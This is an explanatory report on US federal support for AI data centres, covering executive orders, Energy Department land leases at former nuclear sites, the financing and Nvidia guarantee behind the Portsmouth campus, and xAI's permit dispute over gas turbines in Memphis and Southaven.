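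Trump told the Environmental Protection Agency to identify brownfields, where contamination complicates reuse, and Superfund sites, which are being cleaned up under federal law. The agency had 180 days to write guidance on reusing them. Old industrial sites often already have roads, water and high-voltage lines, and few neighbours who oppose redevelopment. But developers worry about becoming liable for pollution left by others, so clear guidance could matter as much to them as a faster review.

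The Army was to consider a standard nationwide permit for data-centre work in wetlands and rivers. Wildlife agencies were to assess ten years of common construction work in a single consultation, rather than consulting separately on each project.

The order tells the commerce secretary to launch a financial support initiative, which "could include" loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements. In an offtake agreement, the government would promise to buy something from the project, perhaps electricity or computing, and lenders could then rely on that income. Guarantees had been on Trump's list of options for more than three months when Sarah Friar of OpenAI suggested a federal guarantee in November 2025 and Sacks promised that there would be no bailout. The order provides no money itself and is "subject to the availability of appropriations", so agencies can draw only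 on programmes that Congress has funded.

### The limits of an order

A president can set federal agencies' priorities and direct how they use their discretion. Trump could not change the Clean Air Act or NEPA by executive order, however, and both orders are limited to what existing law allows. Order 14318 tells the Environmental Protection Agency to develop or change regulations under the Clean Air Act and other laws, but that normally requires a published proposal and public comment, and opponents can then sue. The order also gives developers no enforceable rights, so if an agency misses a deadline, they can complain to the White House but cannot sue on the basis of the order.

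State air agencies can set stricter rules than the federal ones. Biden's order left that power intact and directed the Environmental Protection Agency to explain the technology to state and local officials and help developers with their applications. Trump's order could eventually change the federal rules that states apply, but it cannot require a state to issue a permit.

Counties also keep their zoning powers over private land. Federal land is less subject to local zoning, which is part of its appeal to developers, but ordinary local rules apply once an agency transfers the land to a local body or a company. State utility commissions keep their authority over what a data centre pays for power, even on federal land.

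Executive orders are also easy to revoke. Biden's order lasted 190 days. A company that had signed a lease containing Biden's conditions in that time would still have been bound by them after the revocation, because a new president cannot cancel a contract as easily as an order. The same will apply to Trump's programme, and in the long run the leases will matter more than the order.

### From sixteen sites to four

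The Energy Department began looking for sites while Biden's order was still in force. In April 2025 it asked companies about 16 of its properties, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2025), the department's nuclear weapons agency. On 24 July, the day after Trump signed Order 14318, the department chose Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Trump's order gave the programme political support but can hardly have led to a choice that took months to prepare.

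The Department of Energy wanted sites that could hold power plants as well as data centres, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025). The department had hoped to choose partners by the end of 2025, according to its *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*, but it did not announce the first choices at these four sites until July 2026. It had already announced a separate project at Portsmouth, Ohio, which is not one of the four sites.

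### Paducah: Brookfield and NextEra

The Paducah plant enriched uranium until 2013. On 29 July 2026 the Department of Energy announced that Brookfield, an investment firm, would develop and operate a 1.8 GW data centre campus there. NextEra Energy, a large power company, would build and own the energy infrastructure, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). Big Rivers would provide wholesale electric service and Jackson Purchase Energy Cooperative retail service. The department estimated that the project would involve more than $100 billion of investment, all of it private, and create about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones. It expects construction to finish in 2031.

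NextEra plans 2 GW of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 GW of batteries, which store electricity but do not generate it. The department says that generation and storage would exceed the campus's needs, so surplus electricity could go to the regional grid and help reduce costs for other customers.

If 1.8 GW is the site's total demand, the campus would need 15.8 TWh a year running constantly at that level. The gas plant would generate the same amount at an average of 90% of its capacity, leaving no surplus. It would have a surplus if the campus usually drew much less than its maximum, as most data centres seem to do. Batteries could help at the evening peak or when a turbine failed, but the department gives only their output in gigawatts, not how long they can sustain it. If they could sustain full output for four hours, as is common, they could run the whole campus for less than six hours.

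Biden's order would have required NextEra's gas plant to use carbon capture, or Brookfield to buy new clean power elsewhere for every hour of operation. Without capture, an efficient gas plant generating 15.8 TWh a year would release roughly 6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide over that year.

The $100 billion figure is hard to check because the department has published no breakdown. It comes to about $56 million per MW, more than twice Abilene's cost per MW of site demand. The power plant accounts for little of the difference, since 2 GW of gas generation would cost $6 billion even at $3,000 per kilowatt. The total may include several generations of chips, or it may be too optimistic.

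The department also did not name a tenant, and without one Brookfield would carry much of the risk of an empty campus. NextEra would be somewhat safer because its grid-connected plant could sell power to other buyers. The risk to local households depends on the power service agreement, which the Kentucky Public Service Commission must approve. Jackson Purchase is a customer-owned cooperative, so it has no outside shareholders to absorb a loss. If the agreement lacked a strong minimum payment and the campus closed early, the other customers could have to pay for equipment built to serve it. The department calls the project consistent with Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, but only the commission's decision will bind the companies.

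The government supplies the land and remains responsible for its contamination. ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the site covers about 3,550 acres and that the department expects the clean-up to take until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, including the treatment of a large plume of polluted groundwater. If both schedules hold, the campus will have been running for more than 30 years when the clean-up ends.

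In the department's announcement, Representative Andy Barr of Kentucky praised a "long-term commitment from the federal government to back this project". That commitment may be only a long lease, since the department describes the investment as privately funded. The lease was apparently still unfinished a month later, in August, when Ben Williams, a spokesman for the department at Oak Ridge, said the department was concentrating on completing and signing leases at Paducah and Portsmouth, according to Pounds in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

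### Savannah River: Amentum

Savannah River, where the government once made plutonium and tritium for nuclear weapons, is at an earlier stage. On 20 July 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) selected the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a phased lease. The plan is for a 1 GW data centre with about 2 GW of on-site generation, which NNSA (2026) describes as "natural gas bridging to nuclear energy". The agency said that the selection was not a final lease award and that any agreement would still need permits, safety and security evaluations and other federal approvals.

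The announcement gives no cost, tenant or completion date. It also does not specify whether the 1 GW is site demand or IT load, or whether the 2 GW counts gas and nuclear plants running together or one replacing the other. If both run, the site could export a lot of power. If Amentum builds 2 GW of gas first, it faces the same long wait for turbines as other developers, unless it has already reserved some. The nuclear part looks even less certain, because Order 14318 does not oblige Amentum to replace a gas plant that is already running.

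Water may also become a problem. Van Brimmer (2026), in *Savannah River draws water-thirsty AI data centers on GA-SC border*, counts 12 data-centre projects in the river's basin. Six very large ones would together need about as much energy as New York City, and the power plants that supply them would draw water from the river. Gas and nuclear plants commonly use water for cooling, so Amentum may be competing for it with private developers on both banks, even though its site is federally owned.

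### Idaho and Oak Ridge

Idaho was the first of the four sites to invite applications, on 8 September 2025. They were due on 7 November, and the department expected to announce a selection on 19 December. It seems to have announced none by early December 2026, though it may have been negotiating in private. A developer there would need power, a customer and a lender, but land is unlikely to be the obstacle. The department offered to lease up to 100,000 acres, according to Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*. At roughly 700 acres per gigawatt, a tenth of that area could hold 14 one-gigawatt campuses.

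Oak Ridge had much less land to offer. Pounds describes one tract of 95 acres near the national laboratory and another of 150 acres at a former uranium enrichment complex, including 83 acres that belong to a national historical park. At the same density, the two tracts would hold about 350 MW if none of the land went to a power plant. The department received proposals by its deadline of 1 December 2025 but was turning them down by August 2026. Williams said the department had not ruled out future data centres at Oak Ridge. He gave no reason for the change beyond the focus on other sites, though the small size of the tracts may be part of the explanation.

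Nuclear companies also want land in Oak Ridge. The Department of Energy's *Reuse of Wartime Lands in Volunteer State* (2026) promotes the area as a centre of the nuclear industry. The department has transferred more than 2,500 acres there for reuse, and businesses on that land have announced about $10 billion of investment, including plants to enrich uranium and build small reactors. The two counties around Oak Ridge, Anderson and Roane, have adopted two-year moratoria on data centres. The department itself dropped the proposals for data centres on the two tracts. The counties could not have blocked them, because the moratoria do not apply within the city, which has its own zoning.

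## The Portsmouth site in Ohio: a data centre and gas plants on and beside federal land

Portsmouth is the largest data-centre project that the Energy Department has announced, more than three times the size of Paducah and Savannah River together. SB Energy, a subsidiary of SoftBank, plans a campus with 10 GW of site demand near Piketon, a village of about 2,300 people in southern Ohio. A federal plant there enriched uranium from 1956 until 2001, at first for nuclear weapons. Energy Secretary Chris Wright and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the project at the site on 20 March 2026. The campus had no tenant until August, when OpenAI signed a 20-year lease and Nvidia agreed to guarantee part of it.

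The government plays a bigger role here than in Abilene, mostly in the power supply. The Energy Department leases some of the land, and the Commerce Department is due to become part-owner of gas plants that Japan is supposed to pay for. Private companies would own the data centre.

### Federal and private land

Most of the land identified so far for the project is private, although the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) presented it as a redevelopment of federal land. By April, Pike County Portsmouth DC LLC had leased about 189 federal acres for AI and cloud data centres, according to the department's *Environmental Site Assessment (ESA) of Batch 1 Leased Property* (2026). SB Energy's *Portsmouth Data Center*, a notice to the federal permitting council, describes about 2,700 acres of neighbouring private land for data centres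 and gas plants. On these figures, the federal share is less than 7%, but it may grow because the 189 acres are the first batch of a phased lease.

The department's March fact sheet gives neither the rent nor the length of the lease. It does state that SB Energy will pay for "accelerated cleanup and remediation" of the old plant (Department of Energy (2026)), a promise Paducah's developers have not made. SB Energy may be paying for the whole clean-up or only for the extra cost of finishing some of it sooner. The second seems more likely, because officials would probably have mentioned the figure if a company had agreed to take on a bill like Paducah's $17 billion.

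### Japanese money for American gas plants

A trade agreement with Japan funds the gas plants. In July 2025 Japan agreed to pay $550 billion for American projects that the Trump administration would select, and in return the United States lowered a tariff on Japanese goods from 24% to 15%, according to Inside Climate News' *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed*. Portsmouth's share is $33.3 billion, for 9.2 GW of gas-fired generation. The two governments would split the profits equally until Japan had earned an agreed amount, after which the United States would take 90%. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis has compared the arrangement to a loan. Mireya Solís of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, knew of no precedent for one government supplying the funds while another country's president approves the projects.

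SB Energy told investors in its stock-market listing filing that "we do not expect to own or operate the gas-fired generation facilities" (Latitude Media, 2026). Another SoftBank affiliate would operate them. According to *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a joint vehicle of the Commerce Department and an entity of the Japan Bank for International Cooperation, a state lender, would own them. The two governments would therefore own power plants built mainly for one customer. If the campus closed early, they would have to sell the electricity on the wholesale market, perhaps for less than it cost to produce. Japan would bear most of that loss if it does supply all the capital, while the United States would lose its share of the profits.

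Sources disagree on whether the money has arrived. In May, Inside Climate News described the plant as fully funded, although the Energy Department's spokesperson told it only that the first portion was in hand. SB Energy wrote in its notice that the Commerce Department had awarded the funding. Yet in an amended filing on 19 November, the company called the plants "not yet financed or constructed" and said it had no binding or non-binding agreement with any government body on their funding, construction, ownership or operation. The filing deserves the most weight, because it is the latest of these statements and a company can be sued for misleading investors. But it covers only SB Energy's own agreements, so the SoftBank affiliate may have signed one.

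### The power lines

AEP Ohio, the local utility, plans $4.2 billion of transmission works for the campus, which SB Energy has committed to pay for. The main item is a 765-kilovolt line, the highest voltage in use on the American grid, running about 50 miles between a new substation in Pike County and an existing one near the Ohio River. Lines like this normally carry power from large power stations and between states, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*.

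OpenAI expects the first 800 MW to rely largely on AEP's existing power lines. SB Energy attributes the spare capacity on those lines partly to the closure of the uranium plant, which once used an enormous amount of electricity. That spare capacity may be worth more to the developer than the federal land, which is a small part of the site.

In March the Department of Energy promised that SB Energy and AEP "will agree" to a special rate under which the project pays for power plants and lines whether or not it uses the power. Those payments would depend on SB Energy's finances. The company had revenue of $138.7 million in the first half of 2026, mostly from a business that began in solar power, so the transmission works would cost about 15 times its yearly revenue. If SB Energy failed before AEP had recovered the money, other customers could owe the rest unless AEP held collateral or a guarantee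 from a richer guarantor.

### OpenAI as tenant and shareholder

SB Energy would build, own and operate the data centre. OpenAI's leases cover 8,024 MW of IT load and start in phases from 2028 to 2032. The campus would have up to 17 buildings, or about 470 MW of IT load each, more than four times the average for a building in Abilene.

Lenders at Portsmouth would depend directly on OpenAI, which has no investment-grade credit rating. In Abilene, Oracle sits between the landlord and OpenAI, so lenders could rely on Oracle's credit. SB Energy can offer them little reassurance. It had no data centre in operation when it filed for its listing, according to Latitude Media, and $430 billion of its $439 billion in contracted future revenue was for data centres. If the buildings cost as much per gigawatt of IT load as Abilene's, about $18 billion, the campus would need roughly $146 billion, excluding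 chips. SB Energy reportedly hopes to raise $5 billion to $7 billion by selling shares. Nearly all the rest would have to come from lenders or SoftBank.

SB Energy, the landlord, and OpenAI, the tenant, also have other financial ties. OpenAI and SoftBank together invested $1 billion in SB Energy in January, and SB Energy agreed to become a large customer of OpenAI (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI also holds warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price. They were worth $5.5 billion at the end of June, and SB Energy will account for them as a discount on the rent, according to w.media's *SoftBank's AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq*. "They're basically all bankrolling each other," the Columbia economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh said in Inside Climate News' *The Coming Out Party for the Country's Largest Gas Power Plant*. He thought the arrangement could prove "a house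 of cards" if revenue fell short.

The 20-year lease could also end early. OpenAI has termination rights and other remedies tied to milestones, according to Cape Fear Advisors, and SB Energy can end a lease if the required guarantee is not provided on time. SB Energy could therefore lose its tenant if the gas plants are long delayed, even though another company is responsible for building them.

### What Nvidia guarantees

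Nvidia supplies the campus's chips, guarantees about half of the campus and invests in SB Energy. It has paid $1.5 billion in advance for SB Energy shares, at 90% of the price the company sets when it lists, and has agreed to buy another $1.5 billion at the full price. The second purchase lapses if it has not closed by 15 May 2027.

Nvidia's guarantee is much larger. In July newspapers reported that it was considering one of about $250 billion, and investors worried about the risk. By 14 August the Wall Street Journal was reporting a figure below $120 billion, and the companies settled on $105 billion three days later, according to Fortune (2026). The final guarantee covers only the first 4.25 GW of IT load. If the $250 billion was for all 8 GW, the guarantee fell from about $31 billion to $25 billion per gigawatt, and Nvidia reduced its exposure mostly by covering less of the campus.

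The contract is a residual-value guarantee, which means that Nvidia promises to make up the difference if, after a default, the buildings are worth less to a new tenant or buyer than an agreed minimum. Nvidia disclosed the terms in a securities filing on 17 August, which State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) examines clause by clause. Either of two events can trigger a payment:

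- OpenAI becomes insolvent and so defaults on a lease
- OpenAI fails to make payments due under a lease

Nvidia may then take over the lease itself, have the building relet or sold, allow the lease to end, or put off the decision for up to a year while it covers certain costs. What it finally owes is

Nvidia's payment = guaranteed minimum value − amount recovered by reletting or sale

Suppose, hypothetically, that one of the campus's nine guaranteed phases has a minimum value of $12 billion, close to an even share of the cap, and that OpenAI stops paying. If another company signs a lease worth $9 billion, Nvidia pays the remaining $3 billion. If the new lease is worth $12 billion or more, Nvidia pays nothing. If nobody wants to rent the buildings and a buyer offers $2 billion for them, Nvidia pays $10 billion. If all nine phases ended that way, Nvidia would owe $90 billion, which is still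 within the cap.

OpenAI must repay whatever Nvidia pays out. State of AI objects that this duty arises only when OpenAI has shown it cannot pay. That is nearly right, but a company can miss payments when it is short of cash and recover later, so the promise has some value. If OpenAI became insolvent, Nvidia would have to claim alongside its other creditors.

Sources differ on what the guarantee covers. The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* distinguishes between the two, whereas Nvidia's quarterly report describes the guarantees as limited to "defined portions of lease and power payments". Both descriptions can be true if the minimum value is calculated from payments that the tenant should have made. According to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap*, a brief summary of the contract, the minimum includes power and transmission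 costs as well as the data centre. That would help explain why the cap per gigawatt is higher than the cost of Abilene's buildings. It might also give AEP's other customers some protection if the campus failed, depending on who has first claim on the money. The August filing did not include the schedule of minimum values, which would show Nvidia's likely losses far better than the cap does.

Each guarantee generally takes effect only when the lease for that phase begins, so under these terms the lenders could not collect from Nvidia if SB Energy ran out of money with the buildings half finished. Nvidia expects the first phase in its fiscal year 2029, roughly calendar 2028. The amount Nvidia has at risk rises as phases open and falls over each 20-year lease. The guarantees also end if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating.

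SiliconANGLE reported from SB Energy's filing that Nvidia has only an option to guarantee the other half of the campus, about 3.8 GW. If Nvidia declines, OpenAI must find another guarantor, and few companies could fill that role.

### Is it a good bet for Nvidia?

Nvidia wants to sell chips to the campus. In exchange for its guarantee, the site will use only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* estimates that each generation of equipment for the first 4.25 GW would contain about 1.5 million GPUs and bring in $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. The Nvidia division that makes this equipment kept 71% of its revenue as operating profit in the quarter to July 2026. At that margin, one generation would earn $107 billion to $142 billion in operating profit, more than the most Nvidia could lose on the guarantee.

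This makes the deal look somewhat better than it is. While chips are scarce, Nvidia could sell many of them to other buyers without guaranteeing anything, so only the sales it would not have made otherwise should count. But Nvidia can afford a large loss at present, since its operating profit in that quarter alone was about $64 billion.

A more serious problem is that any default by OpenAI would probably come in a bad year for the whole industry. Nvidia argues that its chips run almost any AI software, so a cloud company or another laboratory could take over the capacity. Oracle's experience in 2026 supports this, as customers were using nearly all of its GPUs that year. But nobody has relet a campus of several gigawatts, and if OpenAI had just failed, other AI companies might be cutting back too. Nvidia's profits would be falling at the same time. The guarantee is therefore worth least in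 a general collapse of demand, which lenders to the campus have most reason to fear. It would work better if OpenAI lost customers to a competitor that needed the space.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denies that this is circular financing, in which a supplier funds its own customers' purchases. He says OpenAI will pay the lease. That is true as long as OpenAI has the money, but critics are asking whether anyone would have financed the buildings without Nvidia's credit. Nvidia nearly concedes the point in the same article, where it says that frontier laboratories often grow faster than their ability to borrow.

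### What Pike County would be paid

Tony Montgomery, a Pike County commissioner, welcomed the project but worried in July about being left "with a bunch of buildings that maybe we can't use". On 18 November the county published terms it had proposed to SB Energy and asked residents for comments. Each building would be exempt from property tax for 15 years. In return, schools and local governments near the campus would receive $1.5 billion over time.

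Only $120 million of that is due whether or not any building operates, according to Pike County (2026). The rest is due at about $5.4 million a year per operating building, so the full amount depends on all 17 opening. If SB Energy stopped after two, the total would be about $282 million. A separate $300 million would come in three instalments as SB Energy financed the first, third and fifth buildings, but only if a new port authority exempted construction materials from sales tax. The county has also asked for guaranteed payments in place of some of the sales tax on computers.

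The gas plants and AEP's transmission facilities would get no tax exemption under these terms. But local governments generally cannot tax federal property, so the Commerce Department's part-ownership could complicate any tax on the gas plants.

### Announcements and applications

Far less of the project has reached the permit stage than the announcements suggest:

| Part | Announced | Position in the latest records |
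|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 10 GW of site demand in up to 17 buildings | Federal review of two buildings |
| Gas plants | 9.2 GW | 1.77 GW before Ohio's siting board; 5 GW at an earlier stage; about 3.5 GW only in a filing with PJM |
| Gas pipeline | A new interstate line | No application by 12 November |
| Power lines | $4.2 billion of works | Settlement filed in the siting case on 3 November, with PJM's study among its conditions |

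Cape Fear Advisors found the gas plants and the pipeline in state and PJM dockets. The three plants total about 10.3 GW, more than the 9.2 GW in the trade deal. SB Energy told residents in July that it would arrange 800 MW itself, which accounts for most of the difference. The applicant for the plants is Portsmouth Gas DevCo, and SB Energy does not explain in its filing how that company relates to the Japanese programme.

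**Federal review.** SB Energy applied on 27 May 2026 for a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, which it needs because construction would affect streams and wetlands. The Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026) announced that in June the project became the first data centre in the FAST-41 programme, which sets a public timetable for federal permits. The timetable originally ran to late December. The Permitting Dashboard's *PORTS Technology Campus* (2026) shows that on 28 September the council's director gave the Corps more time for its environmental assessment and permit decision. It now lists 29 January 2027 as the expected completion date and two of four processes as finished.

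The scope of the review matters more than the one-month delay. The review covers two buildings on about 1,300 acres of private land, while SB Energy's notice had described several buildings and gas plants on 2,700 acres. The remaining buildings may need separate permits. The Corps is also preparing an environmental assessment, the shorter kind of review under NEPA. Opponents could argue in court that the Corps had split one large project into parts, but they would have to show that the parts belong together.

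Under the Clean Water Act, the Corps cannot issue its permit until Ohio certifies that the work meets state water standards or gives up its right to decide. Ohio's Environmental Protection Agency can therefore delay the federal timetable. In July it found the application incomplete and asked for more information on wetlands, endangered species and alternatives. It then scheduled a public meeting for 4 November on a plan that would affect 14 streams and 18 wetlands (Salley, 2026, *Ohio EPA to take public comment Nov. 4 on PORTS wetland permits*).

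The data centre should need less water once it is running. OpenAI plans to cool it with air and a closed water loop, and expects it to use about as much water as an office building with a similar number of people. Susan Tierney, an energy consultant and former regulator, doubted that a safe, reliable water supply would be easy to arrange in an area with a history of nuclear contamination.

The gas turbines also need air permits from the same state agency. According to *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (Salley, 2026), new applications to the agency in October described six data-centre buildings and a large gas plant. The state may therefore be reviewing three times as many buildings as the Corps.

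The Ohio Power Siting Board decides on power plants and major transmission lines, but not on data centres. In November it approved gas plants for two data centres in other counties, one with 1,350 MW of generation, according to Pickerington Online's *OPSB Approves Natural Gas Power Plant in Millersport* (2026). Those plants will not connect to the grid, which makes them simpler than Portsmouth's. The board's staff report on the 1.77 GW plant was due on 5 December, with hearings on 10 December and 6 January. The developer hopes to start building in the first quarter of 2027.

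### Gas, turbines and cost

Timothy Fox of the research firm ClearView Energy Partners calculated that 9.2 GW of gas plants running 90% of the time would burn 1.2 billion cubic feet of gas a day. That is a fifth of Ohio's 2024 production. Each year the plants would generate 72.5 TWh, or 1.7% of US electricity consumption, and release about 24 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Ohio and its neighbours have plenty of gas, so building the pipeline is harder than finding the supply, and the developers seem to have made the least progress on the pipeline. An interstate pipeline needs FERC's approval and usually has to cross many people's land.

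Turbines are the other bottleneck. SB Energy said in the spring that SoftBank had reserved enough of them from GE Vernova and other suppliers. A poster at SB Energy's July open house listed three types, from small ones derived from jet engines to the largest and most efficient. A mixture helps a plant follow changes in demand, but it may also mean that the developer took whatever was available. In November SoftBank recorded a $3.7 billion charge to back out of reservations for power equipment. Nine days later, SB Energy still told investors that it had access to turbines that met its timetable. SoftBank may have given up equipment meant for other sites, but the assurance from the spring now looks less reliable.

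The plants would cost $3,586 per kilowatt, two to three times as much as an efficient gas plant cost two years earlier, according to Ric O'Connell of GridLab, a non-profit that advises on the grid. He told Inside Climate News that "the whole thing doesn't add up" and expected the next administration to shrink or cancel the project. The price alone is unlikely to deter OpenAI. A gigawatt of generation at that price costs $3.6 billion, while one generation of equipment costs $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt of IT load, based on Nvidia's figures, so OpenAI is better off paying for expensive power than leaving chips idle. The high cost is a bigger problem for the plants' owners, who would have to compete with cheaper power stations if OpenAI left.

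Wright promised at the announcement that the project would not raise household electricity or gas bills. Mike Hogan of the Regulatory Assistance Project, a former gas plant developer, saw a "Sherman tank-sized hole" in that idea. SB Energy can pay for every line and plant and still push up the price of gas, which households use for heating. Portsmouth would burn only about 1% of the country's gas, so its effect on national prices would probably be small. But Hogan's concern included the other gas plants that developers are planning, and local prices could rise more if pipelines filled up.

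The Energy Department says it is "fully committed" to finishing the campus, and Tim Walsh, the assistant secretary in charge of the clean-up, was still promoting it in October, according to *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio* (Steffen, 2026). But Trump's term ends in January 2029, and OpenAI's leases are due to start in phases until 2032. Japan is supposed to pay by the end of the term, which would partly protect the project from a change of president.

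### How much could open in 2028

Satellite images from late October and early November show cleared land near the first two buildings but no foundations, according to Cape Fear Advisors. SB Energy had said construction would begin in the summer. The company also still has to raise much of the money. In August, people familiar with the plans told Reuters, in a story carried by Euronext, that the companies had not settled the financing structure. By October, SB Energy was considering delaying its share sale until December or 2027, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*.

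The first 800 MW could still be ready in 2028, as planned. Inside Climate News describes that figure as electricity demand, which would mean about 640 MW of IT load at the campus's overall ratio. In Abilene, Crusoe started work in June 2024, and Oracle had delivered 618 MW 27 months later. SB Energy has about 25 months until the end of 2028, and it has less experience than Crusoe and much larger buildings to construct. But it can use AEP's existing lines for this phase and does not have to wait for the gas plants. The other 9.2 GW of demand needs new power plants and lines, and probably a pipeline, which nobody had applied to build by mid-November.

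## xAI's gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, avoided most of the wait for a power supply at its Colossus data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, by bringing in gas turbines. It installed them first in Memphis and then just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and started them without air permits. Mississippi's environmental agency had told the company that the Southaven turbines did not need permits. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil rights organisation, sued over the Southaven turbines in April 2026, and in October a federal judge rejected the company's claim that they were exempt.

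*The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026) reports that the grid could not deliver enough electricity on xAI's schedule. It cites a Cleanview estimate that an AI data centre can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, getting 400 MW one year sooner would bring in at least $4 billion. xAI uses much of its computing to train its chatbot, Grok, and training earns nothing until customers pay for the finished model. Even so, the estimate helps explain why a company would accept costly temporary turbines.

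Fewer firms are involved here than at Stargate's Abilene campus. One xAI subsidiary, CTC Property, leases the land for the first data centre, Colossus 1. Another, MZX Tech, owns the Southaven power plant and its land, according to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026). xAI and its subsidiaries own the data centres. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in early 2026 and now calls the business SpaceXAI. If demand for Grok fell short, SpaceX's shareholders would probably bear most of the loss, though turbines on trailers are easier to move or sell than a conventional power plant.

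### From 16 turbines to 69

Colossus 1 is next to Boxtown, a historically Black neighbourhood of Memphis. Colossus 2 is in Whitehaven, also in Memphis, about a mile from the Southaven plant that supplies it with power. In this table, the figures up to January 2026 come from the NAACP and those for July come from Gaffney.

| Date | Site of the turbines | Turbines without an air permit | Generating capacity |
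|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Memphis | 16 | 105 MW |
| March 2025 | Memphis | 35 | 421 MW |
| October 2025 | Southaven | 18 | 400 MW |
| January 2026 | Southaven | 27 | At least 495 MW |
| July 2026 | Southaven | 69 | 1,775 MW |

In July 2025 the Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, approved 15 turbines for Colossus 1. The permit covers different machines from the original 35 and limits emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, to 87 tons a year.

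MZX Tech bought the Southaven land the same month and had three turbines there by 1 August. Crusoe took 13 months to build its smaller gas plant in Abilene. The October figure of 400 MW came from xAI's consultants. The NAACP's own ratings for the same 18 turbines add up to at most 366 MW, so its January total is probably conservative.

A satellite image taken a week before the NAACP sued still showed 27 turbines. By June there were 57, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). In July, Stanciuc's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (2026) reported a count of 59 from regulators' emails. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order*, negotiated with MZX Tech later that month, listed 69. Most of the growth therefore seems to have come after the lawsuit began.

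xAI is also building a permanent plant on the same property, with 41 turbines and 1,200 MW of generation. Mississippi approved it on 10 March 2026 despite an outcry from neighbours, as Hardiman (2026), in *Mississippi regulators approve xAI turbines in Southaven*, reported. The company had shut off 11 of the temporary turbines by 31 August, according to SuperTalk Mississippi's *SpaceXAI shuts off 11 temporary turbines powering Southaven data center* (2026), and told the Memphis Flyer that the rest would be gone by July 2027. Its need for power in the area may keep growing, however. In late October Musk announced two more data centres for Southaven, according to Harress (2026), in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*.

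### When a turbine needs an air permit

Under the Clean Air Act, each state writes a plan for meeting federal air-quality standards. Once the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves the plan, the rules in it can be enforced in federal court as well as by the state.

The permit rules at issue apply to stationary sources, which Mississippi's plan defines as any building, structure, facility or installation that emits a regulated pollutant. Mobile sources, such as cars, trains and construction machinery, come under separate rules. A turbine on a trailer can be stationary under the federal emission standards for turbines. They define a turbine as stationary if it does not propel itself while doing its job, and allow it to "be mounted on a vehicle for portability".

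The permit a stationary source needs depends on its potential to emit. This is the most pollution it could release in a year if it ran at full capacity for all 8,760 hours. Pollution controls or shorter running hours lower the figure only if the operator is legally bound to them. Engineers usually state a turbine's emissions in pounds per hour, and a US ton is 2,000 pounds, so

potential to emit in tons a year = pounds per hour × 8,760 ÷ 2,000

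Suppose a 25 MW turbine emits 23 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour. Its potential to emit is 101 tons a year. In an area that officially meets the air standards, a plant like Southaven's counts as a major source at 250 tons, so two of these turbines would stay below the threshold and a third would exceed it. If a permit required equipment that removed 90% of the nitrogen oxides, each turbine would count for about 10 tons, and a company could install 24 and stay below the threshold. If the company fitted the same equipment voluntarily, each turbine would still count for 101 tons.

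The NAACP estimates that the 27 turbines that were at Southaven in January could emit about 1,700 tons a year, nearly seven times the threshold. A major source needs a permit before construction. To get one, the builder must show by computer modelling that the plant will not push local air pollution over the federal limits. The builder must also use the "best available control technology", which means cutting pollution as much as the regulator considers achievable after weighing costs and other effects. The public can comment before the regulator decides.

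Mississippi requires a construction permit even for a smaller stationary source, unless it fits one of 15 exclusions. These cover mobile sources but not temporary ones. A separate federal rule for especially toxic pollutants has a much lower threshold of 10 tons a year for any one of them. The NAACP puts the 27 turbines' potential emissions of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer, at 19 tons a year.

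### Mississippi's exemption

On 25 July 2025 Brent Mayo, xAI's vice president of operations, told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality that the company planned to use turbines in Southaven and believed it could do so without permits. The department agreed four days later, provided that each turbine stayed on a trailer and left within 12 months.

The time limit applies to each machine, so a plant made up of these machines can run for much longer than a year. The first turbines arrived in Southaven in August 2025 and the last are due to leave in July 2027. On this reading, a company that kept replacing old trailers with new ones could run a large power plant indefinitely without a permit.

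Mississippi has also extended the limit itself. The July 2026 order required xAI to start retiring the turbines on 18 August but lets some stay up to five months past their original deadline (Rozier, 2026, *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*). The state granted the extension because the permanent turbines were delayed (Lin, 2026, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*). Environmental groups objected that the order would allow another year of "illegal air pollution into communities" (Memphis Flyer). The department maintains that the turbines comply with state rules.

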